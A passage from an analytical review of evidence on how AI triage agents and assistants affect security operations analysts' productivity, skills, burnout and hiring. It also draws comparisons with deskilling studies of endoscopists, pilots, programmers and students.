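Banstola and colleagues report that the agent reduced the time spent per ticket by about 40%, based on eight tickets that the university fieldworkers worked both by hand and with the agent. Counting only first attempts, so that familiarity with a case doesn't distort the times, the reduction is 37%, from about 16 minutes by hand to about 10 with the agent. However, the first-attempt comparison is between different tickets, and the testers had built the agent themselves.

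The later data come from analysts who had not built the agent. For tickets handled by hand, the ticketing system did not record when analysts started work, so the only comparison is with estimates they gave in interviews before they had the agent.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Own estimate by hand | Own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
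| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine case, 20–30 for a complex one | 10 minutes per ticket |

The times with the agent include interruptions and even nights when a ticket stayed open, so they overstate the work involved. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30–50%. This is plausible for A2 and A3, but for A5 it depends on the analyst's own estimate, because the measured time is more than twice what A5 had quoted for a routine case. Such estimates can be far off, as the novices' were in Microsoft's early trial of Security Copilot. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked those it handled well.

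Microsoft's data from live operations cover far more organisations, but in much less detail. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) matched 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. They measured how long analysts took to resolve an incident, which is a group of related alerts that Microsoft's software presents as one case.

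Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among the others over the same period. Roughly, the reduction linked to Copilot is:

1 − (adopters' time after ÷ before) / (non-adopters' time after ÷ before)

In an invented example, if the average falls from 60 to 40 minutes among adopters and from 60 to 57 among non-adopters, the reduction attributed to Copilot is 1 − (40/60) / (57/60), or about 30%. This excludes the 5% improvement that non-adopters also made.

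Bono and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how quickly adopters and the comparison group resolved incidents in the first two months after adoption. From the third month, adopters were 30% faster, a result that only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Other reasonable analyses gave time savings of about 23% to 34%, not all of them significant. The researchers suggest that organisations needed time to fit Copilot into their work.

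All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but they acknowledge the main weakness of their analysis, which is that organisations chose whether to buy Copilot. One that bought it after a budget increase might also have hired analysts or bought other tools. The organisations that expected the largest benefit were also the most likely to buy it. The main analysis excludes adopters that had used Copilot fewer than 200 times and incidents that analysts did not resolve within 12 hours.

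Resolution time is also a limited measure because it falls both when analysts investigate faster and when they dismiss incidents with less care. Bono and colleagues did not check whether the analysts' conclusions were right. They also classified whole organisations as users, so their comparison does not show whether Copilot helped with a particular incident.

### Evidence about skill

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The changed verdicts and the invented address support this view. In addition, analysts added at least one image that the agent had not captured in 51 of the 108 tickets. This suggests that they still consulted some source themselves in those tickets, which gave them a little of the practice that the agent would otherwise have removed.

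Analysts questioned or redirected the agent in only 17 tickets. They most often asked for raw evidence, then for changes to the report's format or length. In a few cases they pointed out a step the agent had missed. The figure understates how much they checked, because an analyst could read the evidence and correct the report without messaging the agent. In most tickets, then, the analyst started the agent, waited, and used or rejected the result. The analyst still judged the case but did not choose what to look for next.

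Comments from one analyst, A2, support both sides of the argument. A2 said that the agent reduced the time spent on "boring procedural tasks" and allowed deeper and better analysis, which is what supporters of automation hope for. Near the end of the study, A2 also said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", the team's name for the agent. An analyst who relies on an agent this way can get better at weighing evidence but lose practice at finding it.

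The study could not have detected such a loss. The tickets cover about three months, a short time given the pace of forgetting in the meta-analysis of skill retention, and the analysts had not completely stopped practising. Only people with at least six months in the SOC took part, because managers wanted users who were less likely to miss the agent's mistakes. This precaution was sensible, but it means the study provides no evidence on whether beginners learn to triage when an agent does the searching.

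The analysts' caution may not last. They had a strong reason to check the agent's work because it had no official approval and they used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues say the analysts' trust could change if management formally adopted the agent. SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* worried more about missed attacks as they delegated more to language models.

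Analysts at the university SOC sometimes had to work unaided when the agent went offline for maintenance, and A2, A3 and A5 asked when it would be back. Banstola and colleagues report these requests as a sign that the agent had become part of normal work. Such outages could serve as small tests of unassisted performance if researchers recorded when analysts started each ticket and had their verdicts independently checked. Researchers would also need to compare the results with the same analysts' work before the agent arrived, and to allow for the disruption of losing a familiar tool without warning.

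### Evidence about burnout

None of these researchers measured burnout. Analysts at the university and the multinational said that AI saved them time or effort, and some liked it. Their comments suggest that the tools removed tedious work, but not that the analysts felt less exhausted, less cynical or more effective. The researchers also listened to the analysts' complaints and changed the tools to suit them. One analyst at the multinational had never seen outsiders build tools with the team this way. In the burnout model of Sundaramurthy and colleagues, having more influence over one's work is itself a benefit, so some of the analysts' satisfaction may have come from being consulted.

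A2 reported spending some of the saved time on deeper analysis, but none of the researchers report whether analysts had to close more tickets per shift or had more time for other work. A SOC could find out by recording ticket counts and hours spent on other work before it introduces the AI and again some months later. It could also give analysts a standard burnout questionnaire at both times.

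## What analysts and managers report in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews cover many more SOCs than the field studies, and they let researchers ask people whether AI has improved their work. The answers are opinions, which are better evidence of satisfaction than of skill.

### Just as satisfied when AI holds them back

In August and September 2026, the software company Swimlane surveyed 500 security staff and managers in the United States and Britain for a report called *The New SOC Career Ladder*. All worked at organisations that already used AI, and most liked its effects. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 43% said they spent less time on repetitive work and more on broader responsibilities, and 35% said they had more time to investigate complex threats.

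Respondents disagreed about how AI was affecting their skills. The table combines Muncaster's overall satisfaction figure with the breakdown in Kitson's (2026) *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*.

| Effect of AI on own skills | Share of respondents | Of these, share whose job satisfaction had improved |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 62% | 92% |
| Held back | 24% | 91% |
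| All respondents | 100% | 88% |

Suppose a manager wants to know whether a particular analyst feels held back, and starts by putting the chance at 24%. If the analyst then says that AI has made the job more satisfying, the chance rises only to about 25% (0.24 × 0.91 / 0.88), so the manager has learned almost nothing about the analyst's skills.

The remaining 14% of respondents, who presumably saw little effect on their skills either way, must have been less satisfied than either group. Only about two-thirds of them can have reported an improvement if the overall figure was 88%. Satisfaction may therefore depend more on whether AI changed someone's job at all than on whether they learned from it.

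On every shift, an analyst feels the relief of doing less copying and searching, but may not notice a missing skill until the AI is wrong or unavailable. Zorz (2026) points out in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* that a satisfied analyst could be growing into a senior investigator or just enjoying a lighter workload. In its report, Swimlane advises security leaders to "measure skill growth separately from employee satisfaction".

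Swimlane sells AI for SOCs, so it benefits from high satisfaction figures. It has less to gain from reporting that a quarter of users felt held back, which makes that result somewhat more credible. The sample excludes SOCs that tried AI and gave it up. Only about 120 respondents felt held back, so the true gap in satisfaction between them and the other users could be several points in either direction.

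The 24% in Swimlane's survey reflects respondents' opinions of their own skills. A newcomer who has always worked with a triage agent has no experience of working without one to compare with, and an experienced analyst may not notice a gradual loss. Answers also depend on the question. In ISC2's survey of professionals who use AI, 37% said it had reduced hands-on learning, but the question was about their workplace, not their own skills. Neither figure measures how many analysts have become worse at triage.

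### Confident of catching the AI's mistakes

Muncaster reports that 92% of Swimlane's respondents were confident they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. Tests of analysts give reason to doubt that confidence. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdict missed nearly half of the attacks it had wrongly cleared. Moosmann and colleagues found that self-confidence did not predict who could explain an alarm.

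About half of the respondents (48%) said they would rely on their own judgement if a recommendation conflicted with the evidence or could disrupt the business. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to isolate a server, but it offers little protection against a false negative, because closing an alert doesn't disrupt anything and the conflicting evidence may be in a log the analyst has no reason to open.

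Roughly one in five of the same respondents named over-reliance as their biggest concern about AI in the SOC, according to Kitson, and Zorz reports that it ranked just ahead of exposing sensitive data. The two answers are compatible, because an analyst may be able to spot a mistake when looking for one but not look during a busy shift. Respondents may also have been thinking of their colleagues.

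### Leaders see more progress than their staff

Leaders in the Swimlane survey were more positive about AI than practitioners, the people who do the daily work. Kitson reports that 74% of leaders and 49% of practitioners described their organisation's use of AI as extensive. Leaders were also more likely to say they could manage more security activities (52% versus 36%). Swimlane notes that the two groups did not come from the same organisations, so the gap doesn't prove that leaders misjudge their own teams.

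The SANS survey found a similar divide over staffing. Crowley reports that 59% of 69 security leaders said management paid close attention to hiring and retention in the SOC, compared with 32% of practitioners. He writes that this gap has appeared every year, but he also says 2026 was the first year with separate questions for leaders. The published figures therefore establish the gap only for 2026.

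Because of this divide, the results of any survey that combines the two groups depend on the proportion of each. With Swimlane's figures, 54% of respondents would report extensive use of AI if one-fifth of them were leaders, and 64% would if three-fifths were. Two surveys could therefore differ by ten percentage points even if the SOCs they covered were the same.

Leaders were also more likely to report that their organisation had redesigned analysts' jobs. Zorz reports that about four in ten respondents worked for employers that had formally rewritten analyst roles around higher-value work, and a similar share said duties had shifted without a formal change. Among those whose employers had formally rewritten the roles, 71% said AI had significantly raised their satisfaction.

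A formal redesign may help, since it can protect the time that AI saves and give analysts authority to match their new duties. But leaders reported both more redesign and more satisfaction, so the link between the two may partly reflect who answered. Company size could also matter, since respondents at firms with at least 10,000 employees were half as likely as those at midsize firms to report a large rise in satisfaction. Researchers would have to follow the same analysts before and after a redesign to separate these explanations.

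### What 25 practitioners had seen and what they feared

Interviews can show why people rely on AI too much. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Jonas Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. All 25 had used language models.

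The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses of language models, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, and drew their ideal workflow. The interviewer then asked them to argue against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks that the researchers had chosen: invented information, bias, declining performance, over-reliance and leaks of sensitive data.

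In almost all the interviews, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, mainly because it could let an attack through. The researchers supplied the list of risks, so over-reliance might not have come first if participants had named the risks themselves. Participants also raised one danger that wasn't on the list, attackers manipulating the model, and many considered it serious.

Most participants blamed over-reliance on people more than on the technology. Thurner and colleagues grouped their explanations into seven human factors:

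- **Lack of expertise:** analysts who know less about the subject trust automated suggestions more than senior staff do.
- **Familiarisation:** constant use makes people less able to check independently.
- **Normalisation:** as trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically.
- **Time pressure:** busy analysts use the output as a shortcut.
- **Burnout and fatigue:** exhausted people have less mental energy for critical evaluation.
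- **Presentation bias:** a wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation.
- **Identification:** people feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI system.

Time pressure and fatigue link relief from routine work to the risk of deskilling. Analysts may check AI's work more carefully if it gives them more time and rest, but if managers fill the saved time with more tickets, analysts will have more AI output to check and more reason to skim it.

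The interviews provide weaker support for the claim about expertise. Some participants thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought language models helped juniors most. If both are right, the people who benefit most are also the least able to notice a mistake. But the phishing trial found that analysts with less than a year's experience caught more attacks than their seniors, so experience doesn't guarantee better judgement on every task.

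Thurner and colleagues recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation, and asked a follow-up question when this was unclear. The distinction matters most for claims about skill.

| Subject | Had experienced | Expected or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Output too generic for customers' systems; nightly backups flagged as data theft; automated handling of one type of login alert | A tool that compares each alert with past cases and recommends an action |
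| Checking | A few people did not always verify output | Analysts skip more and more reviews until the model makes decisions unnoticed |
| Learning | AI-generated training for new staff; juniors asking an AI tool instead of senior colleagues | Analysts who cannot work without AI |
| Safeguards | Experienced colleagues checking output by hand | A second model that checks the first; regular awareness training |

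Participants had already seen some over-reliance, but they predicted a loss of skill rather than observing one. One analyst asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" and expected a generation of staff who would depend entirely on language models. No participant described an analyst who had tried to work without AI and failed.

Analysts and managers described mostly positive experiences of learning with AI. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said that an AI training tool had made it much faster to bring in new staff, especially at an Indian office with high turnover. The tool generated questions by subject and level, so nobody could pass by memorising old ones. This manager's account of speed doesn't show how well the recruits later investigated alerts.

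An engineer at another company liked a searchable AI knowledge base because juniors asked it questions instead of interrupting senior staff. This saves the senior staff time, but it may reduce their contact with juniors, and they could have noticed when a question was based on a misunderstanding.

As participants delegated more to language models, they came to worry most about false negatives that an analyst would accept because of the model's output. SOC staff in earlier studies had complained chiefly about false positives. The security chief with the training tool said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The researchers recorded these fears but did not count missed attacks.

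A majority wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. A SOC that follows this preference has to weigh a lower chance of missing an attack against more tedious work for its analysts. In the earlier example of a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, the agent escalated 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50. If it escalated 10% to reduce the risk of missing an attack, analysts would have to dismiss about 99.

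One participant suggested that over-reliance would not matter if the model never made mistakes. But the experiments on rare targets suggest that a model is harder to check when it rarely makes mistakes, and a single missed attack does as much damage when the error rate is low as when it is high.

Most participants came from Western Europe, and volunteers for a study of language models may be unusually interested in them. The earliest interviews took place when models were much weaker, so complaints about generic answers may become outdated sooner than complaints about missing context. Even a better model can't recognise a backup job it has no information about.

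### Why surveys of burnout disagree

Besides Swimlane and SANS, several organisations have surveyed security staff about exhaustion, fatigue or retention. Kessel cites a workforce study by ISC2. Tines, which sells automation software, published *Voice of the SOC Analyst* in 2022, before today's AI assistants. The research firm Omdia surveyed 500 security professionals for the security company Rapid7, which published results in *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026).

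| Survey | Respondents | Publisher's business | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tines | 468 security analysts | Automation software | 71% felt at least some burnout |
| ISC2 | Security professionals in general | Certification and training | 47% felt overwhelmed by their workload |
| Omdia for Rapid7 | 500 security professionals in three world regions | Security products and services | 98% said AI reduces alert fatigue |
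| Swimlane | 500 staff and leaders at organisations using AI | AI for SOCs | 88% said AI had improved their job satisfaction |
| SANS | 444 practitioners | Security training | 32% said management paid close attention to hiring and retention |

The percentages look inconsistent because the questions measured different things. Tines and ISC2 asked how people felt, while Omdia and Swimlane asked what AI had changed. An analyst whose fatigue has fallen from severe to moderate can truthfully say that AI has reduced it and still feel overwhelmed. The 98% figure doesn't show how many people remain exhausted or how much AI helped.

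Question wording and samples also affect the results. "At least some burnout" includes people with mild symptoms, so it should produce a higher figure than a question about being overwhelmed. Tines surveyed analysts, whereas ISC2's respondents also include people who never handle an alert. Kessel adds that nearly half of ISC2's respondents were exhausted by the pace of threats and technology. New AI tools are part of that pace, so AI could add to one source of exhaustion while reducing another. ISC2 (2026) released a new edition of the study on 9 December 2026, so Kessel's figures come from an older one.

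Alert fatigue, becoming less responsive after seeing too many alerts, is narrower than burnout. Few of the security leaders in Gartner's survey named it as a main cause of burnout. If they are right, AI could reduce alert fatigue for nearly everyone and still leave much of the burnout.

Rapid7 also reports that 97% saw positive outcomes from AI. This figure offers little help in choosing between tools, because a SOC that saves a few minutes on reports and one that has transformed its work both count as positive. In the SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025), by contrast, AI and machine-learning tools came last for satisfaction. Both results could be accurate if people found AI useful but liked their other tools more. Some products may also have improved in the year between the surveys.

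The publishers have different commercial interests. Tines can use a high burnout figure to sell automation, Rapid7 can use a high satisfaction figure to sell AI, and SANS can use a skills shortage to sell courses. The figures can still be true, but these interests affect which questions a company asks and which answers it puts in the headline. Some of the unflattering results are therefore useful. Rapid7 (2026), for example, lists over-reliance and eroding analyst skills among the risks of AI, and found executives 1.6 times as likely as their teams to be highly concerned about how their organisation governs it.

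Leaders in Swimlane's survey were more positive about what AI had achieved, while those in Rapid7's were more worried about controlling it. An executive who has to answer for a missed attack could easily hold both views, so leaders' optimism may not mean they are complacent.

### What keeps analysts in the job

Crowley reports what SANS respondents considered the most effective way to retain SOC staff.

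| Method | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Meaningful work | 26% |
| Career progression | 24% |
| Training | 16% |
| Money | 14% |
| Regularly changing roles and responsibilities | 11% |
| Unknown or unsure | 9% |

Meaningful work was the top answer for the third year running, which suggests that analysts may stay longer if AI takes over the routine work and leaves them more interesting cases. But career progression and training together account for 40% of the answers, and both depend on analysts continuing to learn. An assistant that makes the work more pleasant but slows analysts' development could improve retention at first and reduce it later.

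The question was about methods respondents had found effective, so the answers don't directly show why analysts stay or leave. They also don't show whether AI has changed staff turnover. A SOC could check this by comparing its resignations before and after adopting AI with those at similar SOCs that didn't adopt it, although people may also stay because there are fewer jobs elsewhere.

SOCs also seem slow to act on what they know about retention. In the 2025 SANS survey, 62% of respondents said their organisation did too little to keep talented staff. In 2026, 70% said their SOC reported the number of incidents it handled. This has been the most common metric for ten years and is the one most used to set budgets, so managers have a reason to give analysts more incidents to handle, even if everyone agrees that people stay for meaningful work.

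### Getting the first job

AI could keep some beginners out of the profession, and surveys of analysts would then miss the skills those people never developed. In Swimlane's survey, 47% of respondents expected the profession to become harder to enter. Muncaster breaks this down into 37% who expected employers to demand more of beginners and 10% who expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. Another 41% expected new specialised jobs in overseeing and checking AI, and only 1% thought the career path would stay largely the same.

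Poireault (2026) reports in *AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say* that vendors expect AI to replace routine ticket work and triage but not entry-level staff. Since triage is most of a Tier 1 analyst's job, SOCs will keep entry-level staff only if they give them other work.

Muncaster cites a 2025 report by Abnormal AI, another security vendor, in which 44% of SOCs were preparing to move Tier 1 analysts into more senior roles. In the same report, 73% of analysts said that manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers. Set against the 24% who said AI had held back their skills, this suggests that routine work can hold people back too. But promoting today's Tier 1 analysts doesn't give the people who would have replaced them a way into the field.

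Job advertisements give some evidence of what employers are doing now. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) describes an analysis of postings in the G7 countries by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group that Cisco founded with other technology companies. The analysis used data from Cornerstone and Indeed for October 2025 to March 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All cybersecurity postings | Up 9.5% |
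| Postings with senior titles | Up 65% |
| Postings with junior titles | Up 5.9% |
| Share of postings requiring AI skills | 28.5%, up from 14.2% a year earlier |

Junior postings grew, though senior postings grew much faster, so these data don't show that entry-level jobs are disappearing. The gap in growth is also hard to interpret. If every posting had either a junior or a senior title and the growth rates covered the same period, a 9.5% rise in total postings would mean that senior jobs made up only about 6% of the market at the start. More likely, many postings have neither label, and the growth figures for labelled postings are little help in judging whether the unlabelled jobs are open to beginners.

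The consortium also reports that SOC analysts remain among the most sought-after security staff. It expects the job to become less technical as AI takes over triage, but employers still seem to value technical knowledge. In a May 2026 Cisco survey, security leaders said the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates were hands-on experience with AI agents (49%) and technical depth in security (48%). Beginners used to gain some of that depth by doing the triage that AI now performs.

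In August 2026, D3 Security (2026), a vendor, collected more than 1,600 American job listings in security operations and related fields, and classified 665 of them by what the employer wanted. Engineering jobs outnumbered SOC analyst jobs by about three to one, and 22.7% of the postings required hands-on work with AI or automation. D3 describes the job market as inverting, but listings from a single month can't show a change, and engineers may have outnumbered analysts in such listings for years.

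None of these data separate AI's effect on hiring from other influences, such as budgets and outsourcing. A job advertisement also doesn't show whether the employer filled the job or whom it hired. A stronger study would track how many beginners were hired by SOCs that adopted triage agents and by similar SOCs that did not.

Employers prefer senior staff, perhaps because senior analysts can recognise when the AI has answered the wrong question or handle an incident that it can't resolve. Novices gained far more than professionals in Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot, but those trials used prepared questions with known answers, so senior analysts could still gain more from AI at work.

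Gartner has forecast that by 2030, basic security analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams because they depend too much on automation and AI. This is an informed guess with no measured loss behind it, and a slight decline would fit it as well as a disabling one. To check it, SOCs would have to test their analysts without AI both now and in 2030, because nobody will be able to reconstruct today's unaided performance later.

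## Measured skill change in medicine, aviation, programming and education

Nobody has tested SOC analysts with the AI switched off after months of using it, but researchers have run similar tests in other occupations. The studies of doctors and pilots looked for deskilling, and those of programmers and students looked for missed skill formation. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, since a doctor with decades of practice can lose skills that a student new to a topic has not yet developed.

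### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared only these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the tool's introduction. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000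 colonoscopies.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Critics dispute the cause of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in a comment published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that a heavier workload could explain it. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the three months before they introduced the AI and 1,382 in the three months after. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room to take more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors may look less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues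 had no record of how long each examination took. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

The examinations done with AI add to the doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that the doctors achieved before they had any AI, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Since AI usually raises detection in trials, something else may have lowered it for everyone that winter. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because they compared AI-assisted work with the unaided work of doctors who had already started to rely on AI.

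In The Hospitalist, the researchers argue that a drop across several centres and most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". But screening was suspended nationwide, so a rise in workload could also have affected several centres at once.

If AI did cause the drop, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill they had practised for an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, their attention might return within days, without the retraining that a forgotten skill needs.

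### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not reproduce the result. It followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

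| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies at the start, found more polyps while the AI was on. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level.

This result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ranges from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. The AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had about two years of extra practice by the final phase, which could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

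Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any decline may therefore fade once the AI is gone, which would fit lapsed attention better than forgetting. An analyst who uses a triage agent for only some tickets is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding them improved faster. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

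### Airline pilots without the computer

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a simulator at NASA to test 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. Only two said they at least sometimes practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. The pilots made some errors of speed and altitude, but Casner and colleagues describe these skills as rusty rather than lost.

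The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the planned route automatically, and had them navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Only one got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
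|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what had to happen next. An analyst in the same state could still write a SIEM query but would be unsure which one to run.

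The researchers also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults. Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. When one altimeter began to lag, five of the 16 never checked the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

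About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues think pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills, while those who let it run lose them. The correlation doesn't establish whether the mind-wandering or the poor navigation came first, since pilots who find navigation hard may also stop paying attention to it.

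The researchers tested each pilot only once, which is the study's main weakness. They had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without the computer, so they inferred the loss from the pilots' training. The airport was also unfamiliar to most of the pilots, and the copilot had instructions not to point out mistakes. Still, the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but got much worse at procedures and mental calculation. It also matches the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, in which mental skills faded faster than physical ones.

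### Developers learning a new library

The clearest evidence that workers can fail to build skills when they use AI comes from a randomised trial of software developers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps programs do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

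The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, while the other group averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the typical developer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned by fixing those errors, much as Bainbridge argued that operators learn by acting and seeing the result.

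They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted the developers by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using the AI | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
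| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 developers who used the AI to understand the library averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33%. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more capable or curious. Each row of the table covers only two to seven people, so the table is more useful for deciding what to test next than for determining which habit works.

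Most of the developers had been coding for seven years or more, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So experienced people can also learn less when they use AI on material that is new to them. A senior analyst whose organisation moves to an unfamiliar cloud service is in a similar position.

The trial's main limitation is that it was short. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last or whether the AI group would catch up after a few weeks with Trio. The developers were also told to finish as fast as they could and were paid the same however much they learned. The research took place at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the unfavourable result.

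In an experiment reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had computer science students solve three tasks in C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and analysed results from 55 of them. The ChatGPT group's code scored 89%, compared with 69% for the search group. When students later answered questions about the tasks from memory, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Some questions covered details of the students' own solutions, which are harder to remember for someone who didn't write them, so the gap may overstate the difference in programming skill.

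*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined results from many programming studies and found significant learning gains only where students could still use AI during the test. Those gains probably reflect the tool's ability more than the students'.

Shen and Tamkin's early pilots also show how hard it is to test people without AI. In one, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite an explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin had to switch recruitment platforms and record screens to get a clean comparison.

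### A plain chatbot and a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial in schools. Some high school students used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version built to tutor, which offered hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, and a third group practised without AI. The trial consisted of four 90-minute mathematics sessions. It took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

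According to the preprint's abstract, reproduced in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students did 48% better in practice with the plain chatbot and 127% better with the tutor. Once they no longer had the AI, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had it. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented that loss. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were helping.

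The trial covered only four sessions in one subject at one school, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a year of use, and students now have much stronger models. But because the researchers assigned the version at random, the trial is better evidence than Shen and Tamkin's table that the way people use AI affects what they learn.

In another trial, students learned more with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The later gain would move a student from the middle of the control group to about the 58th percentile. They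 also wrote somewhat better essays without AI a week later, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Contractor and Reyes then read the students' ChatGPT logs. Most of those who used AI worked with it, mainly asking it to explain concepts, and still showed a gain on the later test. About 9% had it write the essay. Their essays got much higher marks on the day, but the advantage had disappeared a week later. That group was only about seven people, and they too had chosen how to use the AI.

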